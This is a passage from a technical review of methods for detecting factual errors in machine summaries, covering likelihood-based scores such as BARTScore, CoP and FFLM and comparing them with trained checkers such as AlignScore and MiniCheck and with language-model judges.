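Even the best version was poor at detecting entity errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because BART gives a fairly high probability to closely related names from the same document. The best version was better at detecting link errors, perhaps because each token's probability depends on the summary text before it. The entailment detector from *SummaC* had roughly the opposite strengths, and averaging the two scores raised the best correlation from 0.32 to 0.38 on arXiv and from 0.51 to 0.59 on GovReport. Each round of tuning took about four days on one RTX 3090 graphics card, while the entailment detector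 needed no tuning.

Matching the training data to the test data can also hurt results if the training summaries are bad. Son and colleagues thought a scorer tuned on XSum might correlate better on XSum summaries, but they decided against one because most summaries by XSum-trained models contain errors. The existing results don't settle whether they were right. On QAGS-XSUM, CoCo with an XSum-tuned BART scored 24.08 when it masked sentences, against 16.5 in the rerun with a CNN/DailyMail-tuned BART. When it masked the whole document, the XSum-tuned version scored slightly lower (19.57 against 22.1).

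### LLaMA in place of BART

Jia and colleagues asked whether the scorer needs to be a summarisation model. They used LLaMA, a decoder-only language model from 2023, without fine-tuning. It has no separate encoder, so it reads the source and the summary as one sequence and predicts each token from everything before it. They put "TL;DR" between the source and the summary to indicate that a summary follows. Such a model can also score a text with no preceding text, which is an unnatural task for a summariser.

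Their score, FFLM, combines three changes in probability. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the tokens of the source and the summary, and leave out the earlier tokens of the same text, which the model always sees:

$$\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{p(y_i \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid x) - \log p(y_i)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta_X^{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p(x_i \mid y)}\bigl[\log p(x_i \mid y) - \log p(x_i)\bigr]$$

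$$\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{p(y_i \mid x)}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid x) - \log p(y_i \mid y, x)\bigr]$$

$\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}}$ measures how much the source helps to predict the summary, and $\Delta_X^{\text{prior}}$ how much the summary helps to predict the source. Both are weighted forms of mutual information. $\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}}$ is a weighted form of CoP with the sign reversed, so it is usually negative and close to zero for a supported summary. The final score is

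$$\text{FFLM} = 0.25\,\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}} + 0.25\,\Delta_X^{\text{prior}} + 0.5\,\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}}$$

Jia and colleagues set these weights by hand to predict human ratings. For yes-or-no decisions they chose them on labelled validation data.

In the invented example of Anna's trip, the two summary terms together give "Oslo" 2.64, "jets" 0.28 and "sister" −1.09, so "sister", the error, ranks last by a good margin. "Oslo" gets nearly all of its score from $\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}}$, which still gives high scores to rare names.

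The factor $e^{p}$ gives more weight to probable tokens, rising from 1 at probability 0 to 2.72 at probability 1, although Jia and colleagues say they want to pay more attention to improbable ones. It seems to help anyway, since dropping it lowered the correlation on all five collections, though by only 0.1 points on one of them.

To see what LLaMA itself contributes, Jia and colleagues also ran CoP and HaRiM with both models. LLaMA has 7 billion parameters here, about 17 times as many as BART. These are Pearson correlations, times 100:

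| Score and model | FRANK-CNN | QAGS-CNN | SummEval | FRANK-XSUM | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP, BART | 56.1 | 73.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| CoP, LLaMA | 59.7 | 74.3 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 19.0 |
| HaRiM, BART | 61.0 | 67.4 | 42.7 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| HaRiM, LLaMA | 56.9 | 68.6 | 56.1 | 18.6 | 9.1 |
| FFLM, LLaMA | 62.2 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 27.0 | 28.3 |

The gain on SummEval is large, especially for CoP. The other changes are smaller and mixed, and both scores lose about 7 points on QAGS-XSUM. In yes-or-no decisions on the SummaC benchmark, LLaMA raised CoP's average balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 70.0% and HaRiM's from 66.1% to 67.1%. Most of CoP's gain again came from SummEval, where its accuracy rose by almost 20 points, while its accuracy on XSumFaith fell by 7 points.

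Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on summaries is unnecessary. That seems right for a model of LLaMA's size, but LLaMA differs from BART in size, architecture and pretraining data as well as in fine-tuning. We can't tell from the table how a fine-tuned LLaMA or an untuned BART would have performed.

Most of FFLM's performance comes from its CoP-style part. Adding the other two parts improves results by 8.9 points on QAGS-XSUM and by about 2 on three other collections, but worsens them by 2 on QAGS-CNN. The least useful part, $\Delta_X^{\text{prior}}$, also takes the most computation because the model has to score the whole source twice.

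#### Larger models and prompts

Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters improved FFLM on all five collections, but going to 13 billion didn't consistently improve it. Jia and colleagues suggest that a larger model memorises more unwanted biases from its training text. They have no direct evidence for this, and chance is a simpler explanation for small differences. The smallest model was OpenLLaMA, a separate reproduction of LLaMA, so the first step changed more than the size. These models are old and small by current standards, and the result doesn't show whether a much larger one would do better.

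*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* also reports that the choice of language model made little difference. But that test compared the average scores of whole systems, which can hide large differences on individual summaries.

Using a model's probabilities worked far better than asking the same model for a verdict. With LLaMA as the scoring model, FFLM's correlation on FRANK-CNN was 62.2, while the best of several prompts got −1.3. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, got 62.7 with FFLM and 17.6 with a prompt. Instruction training made little difference to FFLM except on QAGS-XSUM, where it lowered the correlation by 4 to 5 points.

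Prompting works much better with stronger models. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 50.0 on FRANK-CNN and beat FFLM on FRANK-XSUM by 34.0 to 27.0, so likelihood scoring may beat prompting only with small models. Likelihood scoring also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which companies often don't provide for their best models.

### Newer encoder-decoder models

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general tasks. New encoder-decoder models still appear. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) converts Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 into encoder-decoder models instead of training them from scratch. With similar inference compute, the converted models matched or beat the originals after pretraining and were substantially better after fine-tuning. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) uses the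 same approach for models that handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

There seem to be no published tests of these models as scorers for factual errors, but they look well suited to it. BART reads only 1,024 tokens unless it is extended. One of the Gemma models combines a 9-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter decoder, which would suit EnDeRanker because the large encoder would read the dialogue only once, while the small decoder would score the hundred or more altered sentences. Better fine-tuning should also help, given how much BARTScore gained from it. It is not yet known whether any of this would improve error detection.

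### High scores for a model's own summaries

A summariser searches for text that it assigns a high probability. If the same model then scores that text, the score will be close to the best it could give, whether or not the text is correct.

Son and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using an article about Manchester City's 2–1 defeat at Crystal Palace. They used a BART model to compute HaRiM+ for the model's own summary, the human reference and three faulty summaries.

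| Summary | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|
| BART's own summary | 3.70 |
| Human reference | 1.72 |
| Reference with the wrong player on the bench | 1.56 |
| Reference saying the player was not on the bench | 1.53 |
| Faulty summary by an older system | 1.03 |

BART's own summary beats the reference by about 2 points, more than ten times the effect of either inserted error. It is also wrong, which Son and colleagues don't mention. It says that City lost at the Etihad, their own stadium, and that Yaya Toure stayed on the bench. According to the article, City had been losing away from home, and Toure got them back into the game with 12 minutes left. The summary also says that City spent £500m this season, while the article gives that as a total with no time limit. (The reference isn't perfect either. It says "Easter Monday", and the article only says Monday.)

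The results of He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the bias for plain likelihood. BART scored its own summaries 0.111 above T5's, and T5 scored its own 0.118 above BART's. If the bias is the same for both models, it is the average of the two gaps, about 0.115, and the two sets of summaries are almost equal in quality. A bias of this size could hide a blatant error like "Berlin" in two out of every three 60-token summaries.

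A scoring model's bias towards one system matters most when the scores are used to rank systems. Averaging over a thousand summaries removes most of the random error in the scores but none of a constant bias, so more data only makes a wrong ranking look more certain. The bias does less harm if all the summaries come from one system, because it raises all their scores by a similar amount. Even then, the scoring model may miss errors that it would have made itself.

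*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found self-bias in every evaluator it tested. Like He and colleagues, it advises against scoring summaries with the summariser's underlying model. Its results also suggest a possible bias towards longer summaries.

Models prompted for a verdict are less predictable. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each model's ratings of its own summaries with the average ratings from other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the others did, and Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. This isn't surprising, because a prompted verdict doesn't depend directly on how probable the summary is.

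Researchers can easily use a scorer related to the summariser by accident. Xie and colleagues recommend an independent scorer, but they used a BART model tuned on XSum to score the QAGS-XSUM summaries, which also come from a BART model tuned on XSum. Zhu and colleagues used the same published PEGASUS model to write some of their chat summaries and to score them in EnDeRanker. In those summaries, the phrase that PEGASUS generated will usually rank near the top, even if it is wrong. That may be why PEGASUS gained less from tuning on chats than BART and T5 did.

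### Extractive and abstractive summaries

Jia and colleagues report that scores from BART tuned on CNN/DailyMail also tend to favour abstractive systems, although extractive ones are generally more faithful. LLaMA didn't show this bias. Across the 16 systems in SummEval, average scores from all three LLaMA-based methods had correlations of about 0.9 with the human ratings, while CoP and HaRiM correlated poorly when they used BART. This difference in bias probably explains much of LLaMA's gain on SummEval.

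This can be reconciled with the finding by He and colleagues that a copy of the whole article gets a very high score. A full copy is easy to predict because each sentence follows the one before it in the article, whereas an extractive summary jumps between sentences and often keeps details that BART would have cut. The bias may be in favour of summaries that resemble BART's own, and several of the abstractive systems in SummEval were trained on the same news highlights as BART.

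Other evidence for the bias is weaker than it looks. Son and colleagues found an average correlation with human ratings of 0.295 for abstractive summaries and 0.154 for extractive ones, and describe this as a preference for abstractive systems. But a lower correlation doesn't show that extractive summaries get lower scores. If nearly all extractive summaries are correct, there is little variation in consistency for any score to predict. Yuan and colleagues found BARTScore worse at telling good extractive systems from bad ones, but they were measuring how much of the important content a summary covers, not its factual consistency.

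The scores in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* have the opposite bias, favouring longer summaries and those that copy more. They measure how much a summary helps an untuned language model predict the article.

### Checks before choosing a scorer

A user can check several things without training a detector:

- **Relation to the summariser.** The scorer shouldn't share a base model with any of the systems it compares. Scoring everything again with an unrelated model is a cheap test. If the ranking changes, the scores can't settle which system is better.
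- **Training data.** A model tuned on news highlights is a poor first choice for chats or government reports. It is also worth reading some of the training summaries to see whether they are accurate.
- **Input length.** Koh and colleagues traced the content of reference summaries back to the source documents. The first 1,000 tokens contained only about 20% of it, and the first 8,000 about 80%. A scorer that reads only the beginning will treat correct statements about the rest as unsupported.
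- **Errors against rewording.** Take a few dozen summaries known to be correct. Make one copy of each with a wrong name, time or verb, and another that says the same thing in different words. If rewording lowers the score as much as the errors do, the scorer won't work with a fixed cut-off.

Inserted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, so a scoring model that passes the last check may still miss real errors. Changing the scoring model also means choosing the threshold again, even for EnDeRanker, whose ranks are easier to compare across models than log probabilities.

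## How much labelled data the methods use, and what more would add

The methods called unsupervised here still rely on human work at several points:

| Method | Human-written summaries | Error labels or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | To fine-tune the scoring model | To choose a cut-off for yes-or-no answers |
| HaRiM+ | The same | To choose the weight of 7 |
| CoP | The same | To estimate the share of errors, which sets the cut-off |
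| EnDeRanker | The same | To choose the rank threshold |
| FFLM | None | To choose three weights and a cut-off for yes-or-no answers |

Zhu and colleagues tried rank thresholds from 1 to 10 on four fifths of DiaSumFact, or about 1,070 labelled sentences. They kept the smallest threshold that gave the best macro F1 and tested it on the remaining fifth. This tuning used many labels for a method meant to need none. But the chosen threshold was 2 or 3 for all six scoring models, so a developer without labels could probably start with either value and lose little performance, at least on similar chats and meetings.

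FFLM depends more on its labels. For yes-or-no decisions, Jia and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1, which allows 66 combinations, and picked the best combination for each of the six SummaC collections. Each collection has between 634 and 1,281 labelled summaries for choosing the weights. Without such a set, one could use the weights they chose by hand for predicting ratings, but would still have no cut-off for the yes-or-no decision.

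She et al. set CoP's cut-off so that it flagged about the same share of words as the annotators had marked. This requires only an estimate of how common errors are, which a small random sample can provide. If people check 100 summaries and find errors in 30, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. A bad estimate can cause many false alarms, though. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off to flag 30% of summaries, but only 10% are faulty. Even if the detector ranks every faulty summary below every correct one, two thirds of its flags will be wrong, for an F1 of 0.5.

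Correlating scores with human ratings requires no cut-off, so it doesn't reveal the need for labels to choose one. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, present a score that compares sentence vectors and needs no fine-tuning. They still used labelled validation data to choose its cut-off, and they left out part of one collection because its validation set contained only one correct summary.

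A trained classifier is easier to use without labels from the new domain. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small trained checker, sets the cut-off at the midpoint of each detector's range, usually 0.5, on the grounds that a checker should work on new kinds of text without tuning. Most trained checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. An average log probability has no lower limit, so its range has no midpoint to use as a cut-off.

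A developer with no labels can still sort summaries by likelihood and have people check the lowest-scoring ones first. That works without a cut-off, as long as the summaries are similar enough for their scores to be comparable.

### Training on artificial errors

Making errors automatically is one way to train a detector without paying annotators. Zhu and colleagues took sentences from human-written summaries and swapped names, pronouns and verbs for others of the same kind. For link errors, they replaced words like "because" with words like "so". They made 80,000 altered sentences per class of error and trained a BERT classifier on most of them. It reached 98% accuracy on artificial errors it hadn't seen, but its macro F1 on the real summaries in DiaSumFact was 0.24, the same as the best versions of EnDeRanker.

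They also tested DAE, the trained model that judges grammatical links between words, and two ensembles of four detectors (the BERT classifier, DAE, QAFactEval and EnDeRanker). One combines their outputs by voting, and the other fits a logistic regression for each class of error. The table gives F1 scores.

| Class | BERT classifier | DAE | Vote | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
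| Entity | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Circumstance | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Predicate | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Coreference | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Other | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Macro F1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average of the five error classes | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Flagging every sentence for every class would give an average of 0.15 in the last row, so none of the four is much use overall. The BERT classifier scores best of any detector on coreference errors, but on entity errors it does worse than flagging every sentence.

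The artificial errors were probably too easy to detect. Replacing "called" in "Lucas has called the airport" with a random verb may give "Lucas has eaten the airport". A classifier can learn to spot such sentences without looking at the dialogue. Summarisation systems make more plausible errors, such as "Lucas has emailed the airport".

DAE scores zero partly because of how Zhu and colleagues adapted it. They mapped each type of grammatical link to a class of error, but no type maps to coreference, and only the link between a verb and its auxiliary ("has", "will") maps to predicate errors. DAE scores 0.34 on "other" errors, far better than the 0.12 from flagging everything, so it finds some errors that the other detectors miss.

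Artificial errors cause the same problem in news. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of making such training data with their own method, in which summarisation systems write the summaries, making errors of their own, and a large language model labels each summary as consistent or not. They made all the training data from CNN/DailyMail articles, took 100,000 examples from each method, and trained the same 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on each set. FactCC and Falsesum in the table are two of the methods that insert errors. The figures are AUC in percent, averaged over three test sets for each news source.

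| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment examples only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| Falsesum and entailment | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| TrueTeacher and entailment | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Training on Falsesum improves performance a lot on the kind of article its data came from, but lowers it a lot on other kinds. TrueTeacher avoids this drop, though it has some advantage in the test. Gekhman and colleagues trained their summarisation systems on XSum, so the training summaries were in the XSum style even though the articles came from CNN/DailyMail. The change of domain was therefore smaller for TrueTeacher than for the other methods.

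### A few hundred real labels

The logistic regression in the DiaSumFact test learned from real errors. Zhu and colleagues trained it each time on about 750 labelled sentences, repeating those with the rarer label until both labels were equally common. Its macro F1 was only 0.01 higher than QAFactEval's.

The regression may have performed poorly because it had few errors to learn from (about 27 circumstance errors and 59 predicate errors in about 750 sentences) and because it received only yes-or-no flags from the four detectors. Without their scores, it couldn't tell a borderline case from a confident one. Its score of zero on predicate errors is still odd, because copying EnDeRanker's flags for that class would have scored about 0.2.

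Labels did more for CoP, which computes each token's log probability with and without the summary added to the input. She and colleagues kept the BART model fixed and learned a short sequence of vectors to place before and after the added summary. They put the same vectors in the first run too, with nothing between them, so that the two runs stay similar. If $\ell_t$ is 1 for a supported token and −1 for an unsupported one, training minimises

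$$\sum_t \ell_t \, \text{CoP}(y_t)$$

This lowers CoP's score for supported tokens and raises it for unsupported ones. At most about 80,000 numbers change, or 0.02% of the model's parameters.

On the XSum summaries with marked words, training raised CoP's F1 from 63.72 to 66.56 with 300 labelled summaries and to 69.61 with 1,200. DAE scored 65.00. The first 300 summaries added 2.8 points and the next 900 added 3.1, so the gain per summary fell by about two thirds.

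These counts exclude another 400 labelled summaries that She and colleagues set aside for validation, so the "300-label" version may have used up to 700. It is also unclear whether the untrained score comes from the same 400 test summaries as the other two scores.

The gains differed between summarisation systems. For the one system built on a pretrained model, F1 rose by 1.6 points with 300 labels and by 7.1 with 1,200. For an older system without pretraining, the gains were 5.2 and 8.0. If more capable systems make subtler errors, learning to recognise them may take more labels. Since the training and test summaries came from the same four systems, the results don't show whether the learned vectors would help with summaries from other systems.

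### Checkers trained on related tasks

The case against likelihood scoring is that trained checkers have made it obsolete. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need human labels for errors in summaries, and these checkers don't need them either.

Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ALIGNSCORE*, trained a model to decide whether one text contains all the information in another and doesn't contradict it. They converted 15 existing datasets into pairs of texts, giving 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact verification. To score a summary, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks $o_i$ of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences $l_j$. It finds the chunk that best supports each sentence and averages over the $n$ sentences:

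$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \, \text{align}(o_i, l_j)$$

AlignScore is trained partly on fact verification data, in which people judged whether a piece of evidence supports each claim. Those judgements are close to labels for factual errors, so AlignScore is not unsupervised in the sense used here, although its users don't have to label anything.

Zha and colleagues tested it against BARTScore and QAFactEval. The first three rows are AUC in percent, and the last two are Pearson correlations times 100.

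| Test | BARTScore | QAFactEval | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 80.9 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| TRUE, all 11 datasets | 72.2 | 80.1 | 87.4 |
| TRUE, without datasets used in AlignScore's training | 73.4 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| Seven collections with human ratings | 34.7 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| SAMSum chats only | 15.0 | 38.9 | 44.6 |

AlignScore has the highest score in every row, though its model is smaller than BART, with 355 million parameters against 400 million. Even a version with 125 million parameters scored 87.4 on SummaC. BARTScore's 80.9 on SummaC is only slightly better than the 78.1 from ROUGE-2, which here just counts word pairs shared with the article.

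The 30-point gap on chats is the most relevant one for dialogue summaries. Part of it may come from the scoring model, since Zha and colleagues used BART tuned on news. Tuning on chats helped EnDeRanker with some classes of error, so it might help BARTScore too, though it would have to help a great deal to close the gap.

BARTScore beat AlignScore on one of the 11 *TRUE* datasets, which contains replies from dialogue systems (86.7 against 82.7). But BERTScore and a simple word-overlap measure also beat AlignScore there, so the result seems to be due more to the dataset than to any advantage of using likelihood.

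GPTScore, which uses the log probability of a text under a large language model, is a stronger counterexample. With a version of GPT-3.5, it had a Spearman correlation of 47.5 on SummEval, against 46.6 for AlignScore. SummEval is only one collection, but the result suggests that some of BARTScore's weakness is due to BART.

The full version of TrueTeacher trains on 1.4 million machine-labelled summaries. Gekhman and colleagues raised T5's average AUC on five summary collections from 82.7 to 87.8. The much larger model that supplied the labels scored 84.9. They didn't test BARTScore, but Zha and colleagues did, and their results on the same five collections average 74.9 for BARTScore and 84.8 for AlignScore. The two papers' figures for QuestEval are almost the same, so comparing scores across the papers is probably fair.

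MiniCheck gets by with far less data. Its training set has only 35,000 examples, of which 21,000 are existing entailment examples and the rest come from GPT-4. Part of the new data starts from a human-written claim:

1. A language model splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
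4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If the remaining text no longer supports the fact, the new document and the claim become an example of an error.

This is meant to teach the model to check every part of a claim. In one dialogue summary, airlines say that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview accepts this about the weather and disagrees only about labour, so the sentence contains an error that is easy to miss.

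MiniCheck averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on a benchmark of ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for AlignScore and 66.5% for QAFactEval. It cost $0.24 to run on about 13,000 claims, while GPT-4 cost $107. On meeting summaries, it scored 77.3%, compared with 65.7% for QAFactEval. The comparison in *MiniCheck* doesn't include a likelihood score such as BARTScore, but QAFactEval usually matches or beats BARTScore, so there is little reason to expect that BARTScore would have scored higher than MiniCheck.

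These checkers remain in use. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) measures the factual consistency of generated biomedical abstracts with AlignScore, MiniCheck and a detector from *SummaC*.

But trained detectors can still perform poorly. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes detectors built on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On the summaries in RAGTruth, they had an F1 of 0.39 to 0.45 and a precision of at most 0.34, so about two of every three flags were wrong.

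### Language models as judges

Prompting a language model for a verdict requires no training or cut-off, but in 2023 it did no better than likelihood scoring with a good model. Jia and colleagues' figures for the six SummaC collections average 73.0% balanced accuracy for FFLM, 69.5% for ChatGPT and 65.3% for BARTScore. FFLM used weights and cut-offs chosen on labelled data, while ChatGPT had no tuning, so FFLM's lead may be partly due to labels.

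Judges have improved a lot since then. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, compares several judges' verdicts with human ones on whether statements are factually consistent. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the human labels about 91% of the time. The annotators had an average majority agreement of 92%, so a judge could not score much higher against these labels. The statements come from answers about documents, not from summaries, but the task is similar.

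Likelihood scoring can't match this on current evidence. Cost is still a drawback, at 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question in *DocScope*, which would come to $16,000 to $32,000 for a million summaries with a similar amount of text.

Judges can also be biased in ways that depend on the model. When *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested them on short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, some models consistently marked too many errors and others too few. A developer would need labelled examples from the new domain to notice such a bias, just as with a cut-off.

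*Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports that metrics not based on language models did much worse on multi-turn conversations than on other text. The best method there asked a language model about each point of a summary separately and averaged the scores, taking into account the probability the model gave each verdict. Token probabilities are still useful in such a method, but they are those of the verdict rather than the summary.

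### A model's uncertainty about its own output

Many recent benchmarks of "hallucination detection" include likelihood, but they usually use the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words as it generated them. BARTScore and related methods instead use probabilities from a second model that is given the source.

A summariser's own probabilities and those of a second model can easily disagree. If a summariser misreads a chat and writes with near certainty that Vanessa is waiting at the airport, its own probabilities won't reveal the error, but a second model that reads the chat correctly will give "Vanessa" a low probability. Conversely, a summariser may split its probability between two correct wordings, which makes its output look doubtful. Tests without any source text give a second model nothing to read, so they reveal little about the methods covered here.

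*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors of this kind on 17 datasets. Two of the datasets are close to the present task, namely XSum, and RAGTruth, where texts must agree with the sources provided. One detector is perplexity, which equals $e^{-\text{score}}$, where the score is the likelihood score defined earlier, so the two rank texts the same way. The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over the four main language models.

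| Detector | What it uses | XSum | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the model's own words | 57.9 | 68.9 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | Agreement with other outputs for the same input | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal states and labelled examples | 63.3 | 74.5 |
| PRISM | The same, with a guiding prompt | 65.5 | 67.9 |

SAPLMA and PRISM were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, which raised their scores 5 to 8 points above perplexity on XSum. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA gained about 6 points over perplexity and PRISM lost 1. No detector reached 70 on XSum with any of the four models. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini instead of people, which adds some noise.

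Labelled data also helps when using a model's internal signals to detect unsupported statements in summaries, but the resulting detectors still aren't good. A checker like AlignScore, which reads the source and the summary together, has a clear advantage on this task.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, examined how many labels it takes to combine such signals. They trained simple classifiers on the scores of many detectors, using four language models' answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, as well as code and longer texts. With the full training data, the best ensemble beat the best single detector in 30 of 32 settings. This is a strong result because they chose the best single detector using the test data, which gave it an advantage that a real user couldn't reproduce.

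For short answers, the simpler classifiers often reached their best performance with 100 to 200 labelled responses. The longer texts are a better guide to how much data a summary checker would need. Their smallest training set for one topic had about 50 responses, but each contained about 32 separately labelled claims, making about 1,600 labels in total.

Chauhan and colleagues also trained the ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another of the same general kind, such as a different set of mathematics problems. The ensembles still beat the best single detector in 23 of 28 settings and tied in 2, and their AUC never fell by more than 0.03 compared with training and testing on the same dataset. The researchers didn't test summarisation or larger changes of dataset, such as from mathematics to general knowledge.

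In one of their comparisons, ensembles built only from the token probabilities of a single output beat the best such score in just 11 of 20 settings, while ensembles of methods that compare several outputs did so in 19. Scores based on the average, minimum or entropy of token probabilities are probably too similar for combining them to add much.

### Where unsupervised scoring may still be useful

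**New domains.** Likelihood scoring can adapt to a new kind of text without error labels if enough human-written summaries exist, as Koh and colleagues found with government reports. Detectors trained on artificial errors can fail badly in a new domain, as Gekhman and colleagues showed. But AlignScore and MiniCheck do well on many kinds of text without adaptation. We still need a test that compares a scoring model tuned on chats with these two checkers on the same chats, and DiaSumFact would be suitable for it.

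Methods that need no labelled data may be useful in languages with few resources, since AlignScore and MiniCheck cover only English and many languages have no data for training question-answering models. But a language model can also label summaries in other languages. Gekhman and colleagues used one to make multilingual training data and improved detection in 35 of 45 languages. There seem to be no published tests of likelihood scoring for factual errors in languages with few resources. It would also need a good summarisation model in the language, which may be as hard to find as labelled data.

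Some texts, such as medical conversations, can't leave an organisation's computers, which rules out judges that run on another company's servers. This favours small models, but AlignScore and MiniCheck are also small. FFLM, at 7 billion parameters, is about nine times the size of MiniCheck.

Likelihood has an advantage over both trained checkers in marking the wrong words, because the checkers score whole sentences and don't show which part is wrong. CoP scores every token, and with only 300 labelled summaries, it outperformed DAE. But this evidence comes from old summarisation systems, and a current language model could also name the wrong words when asked. None of the tests described here compares that approach with likelihood.

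Using the model's score as one signal among several has the best support. Koh and colleagues improved on BART's likelihood by averaging it with an entailment score, which required no labels. Ye and colleagues found that a simple combination of different kinds of metrics beat each metric alone. The main evidence against this use is that ensembles performed weakly on DiaSumFact, but those ensembles combined flags instead of scores.

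Chauhan and colleagues point out that finding the best single detector already requires labels, and that the same labels can train an ensemble with almost no extra effort. Some labels have to be held out for testing, though, and a small test set gives only a rough estimate of a detector's performance. If 30 of 100 test summaries are faulty and a detector finds 18 of them, its measured recall is 0.6, but the true value could easily be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.78.
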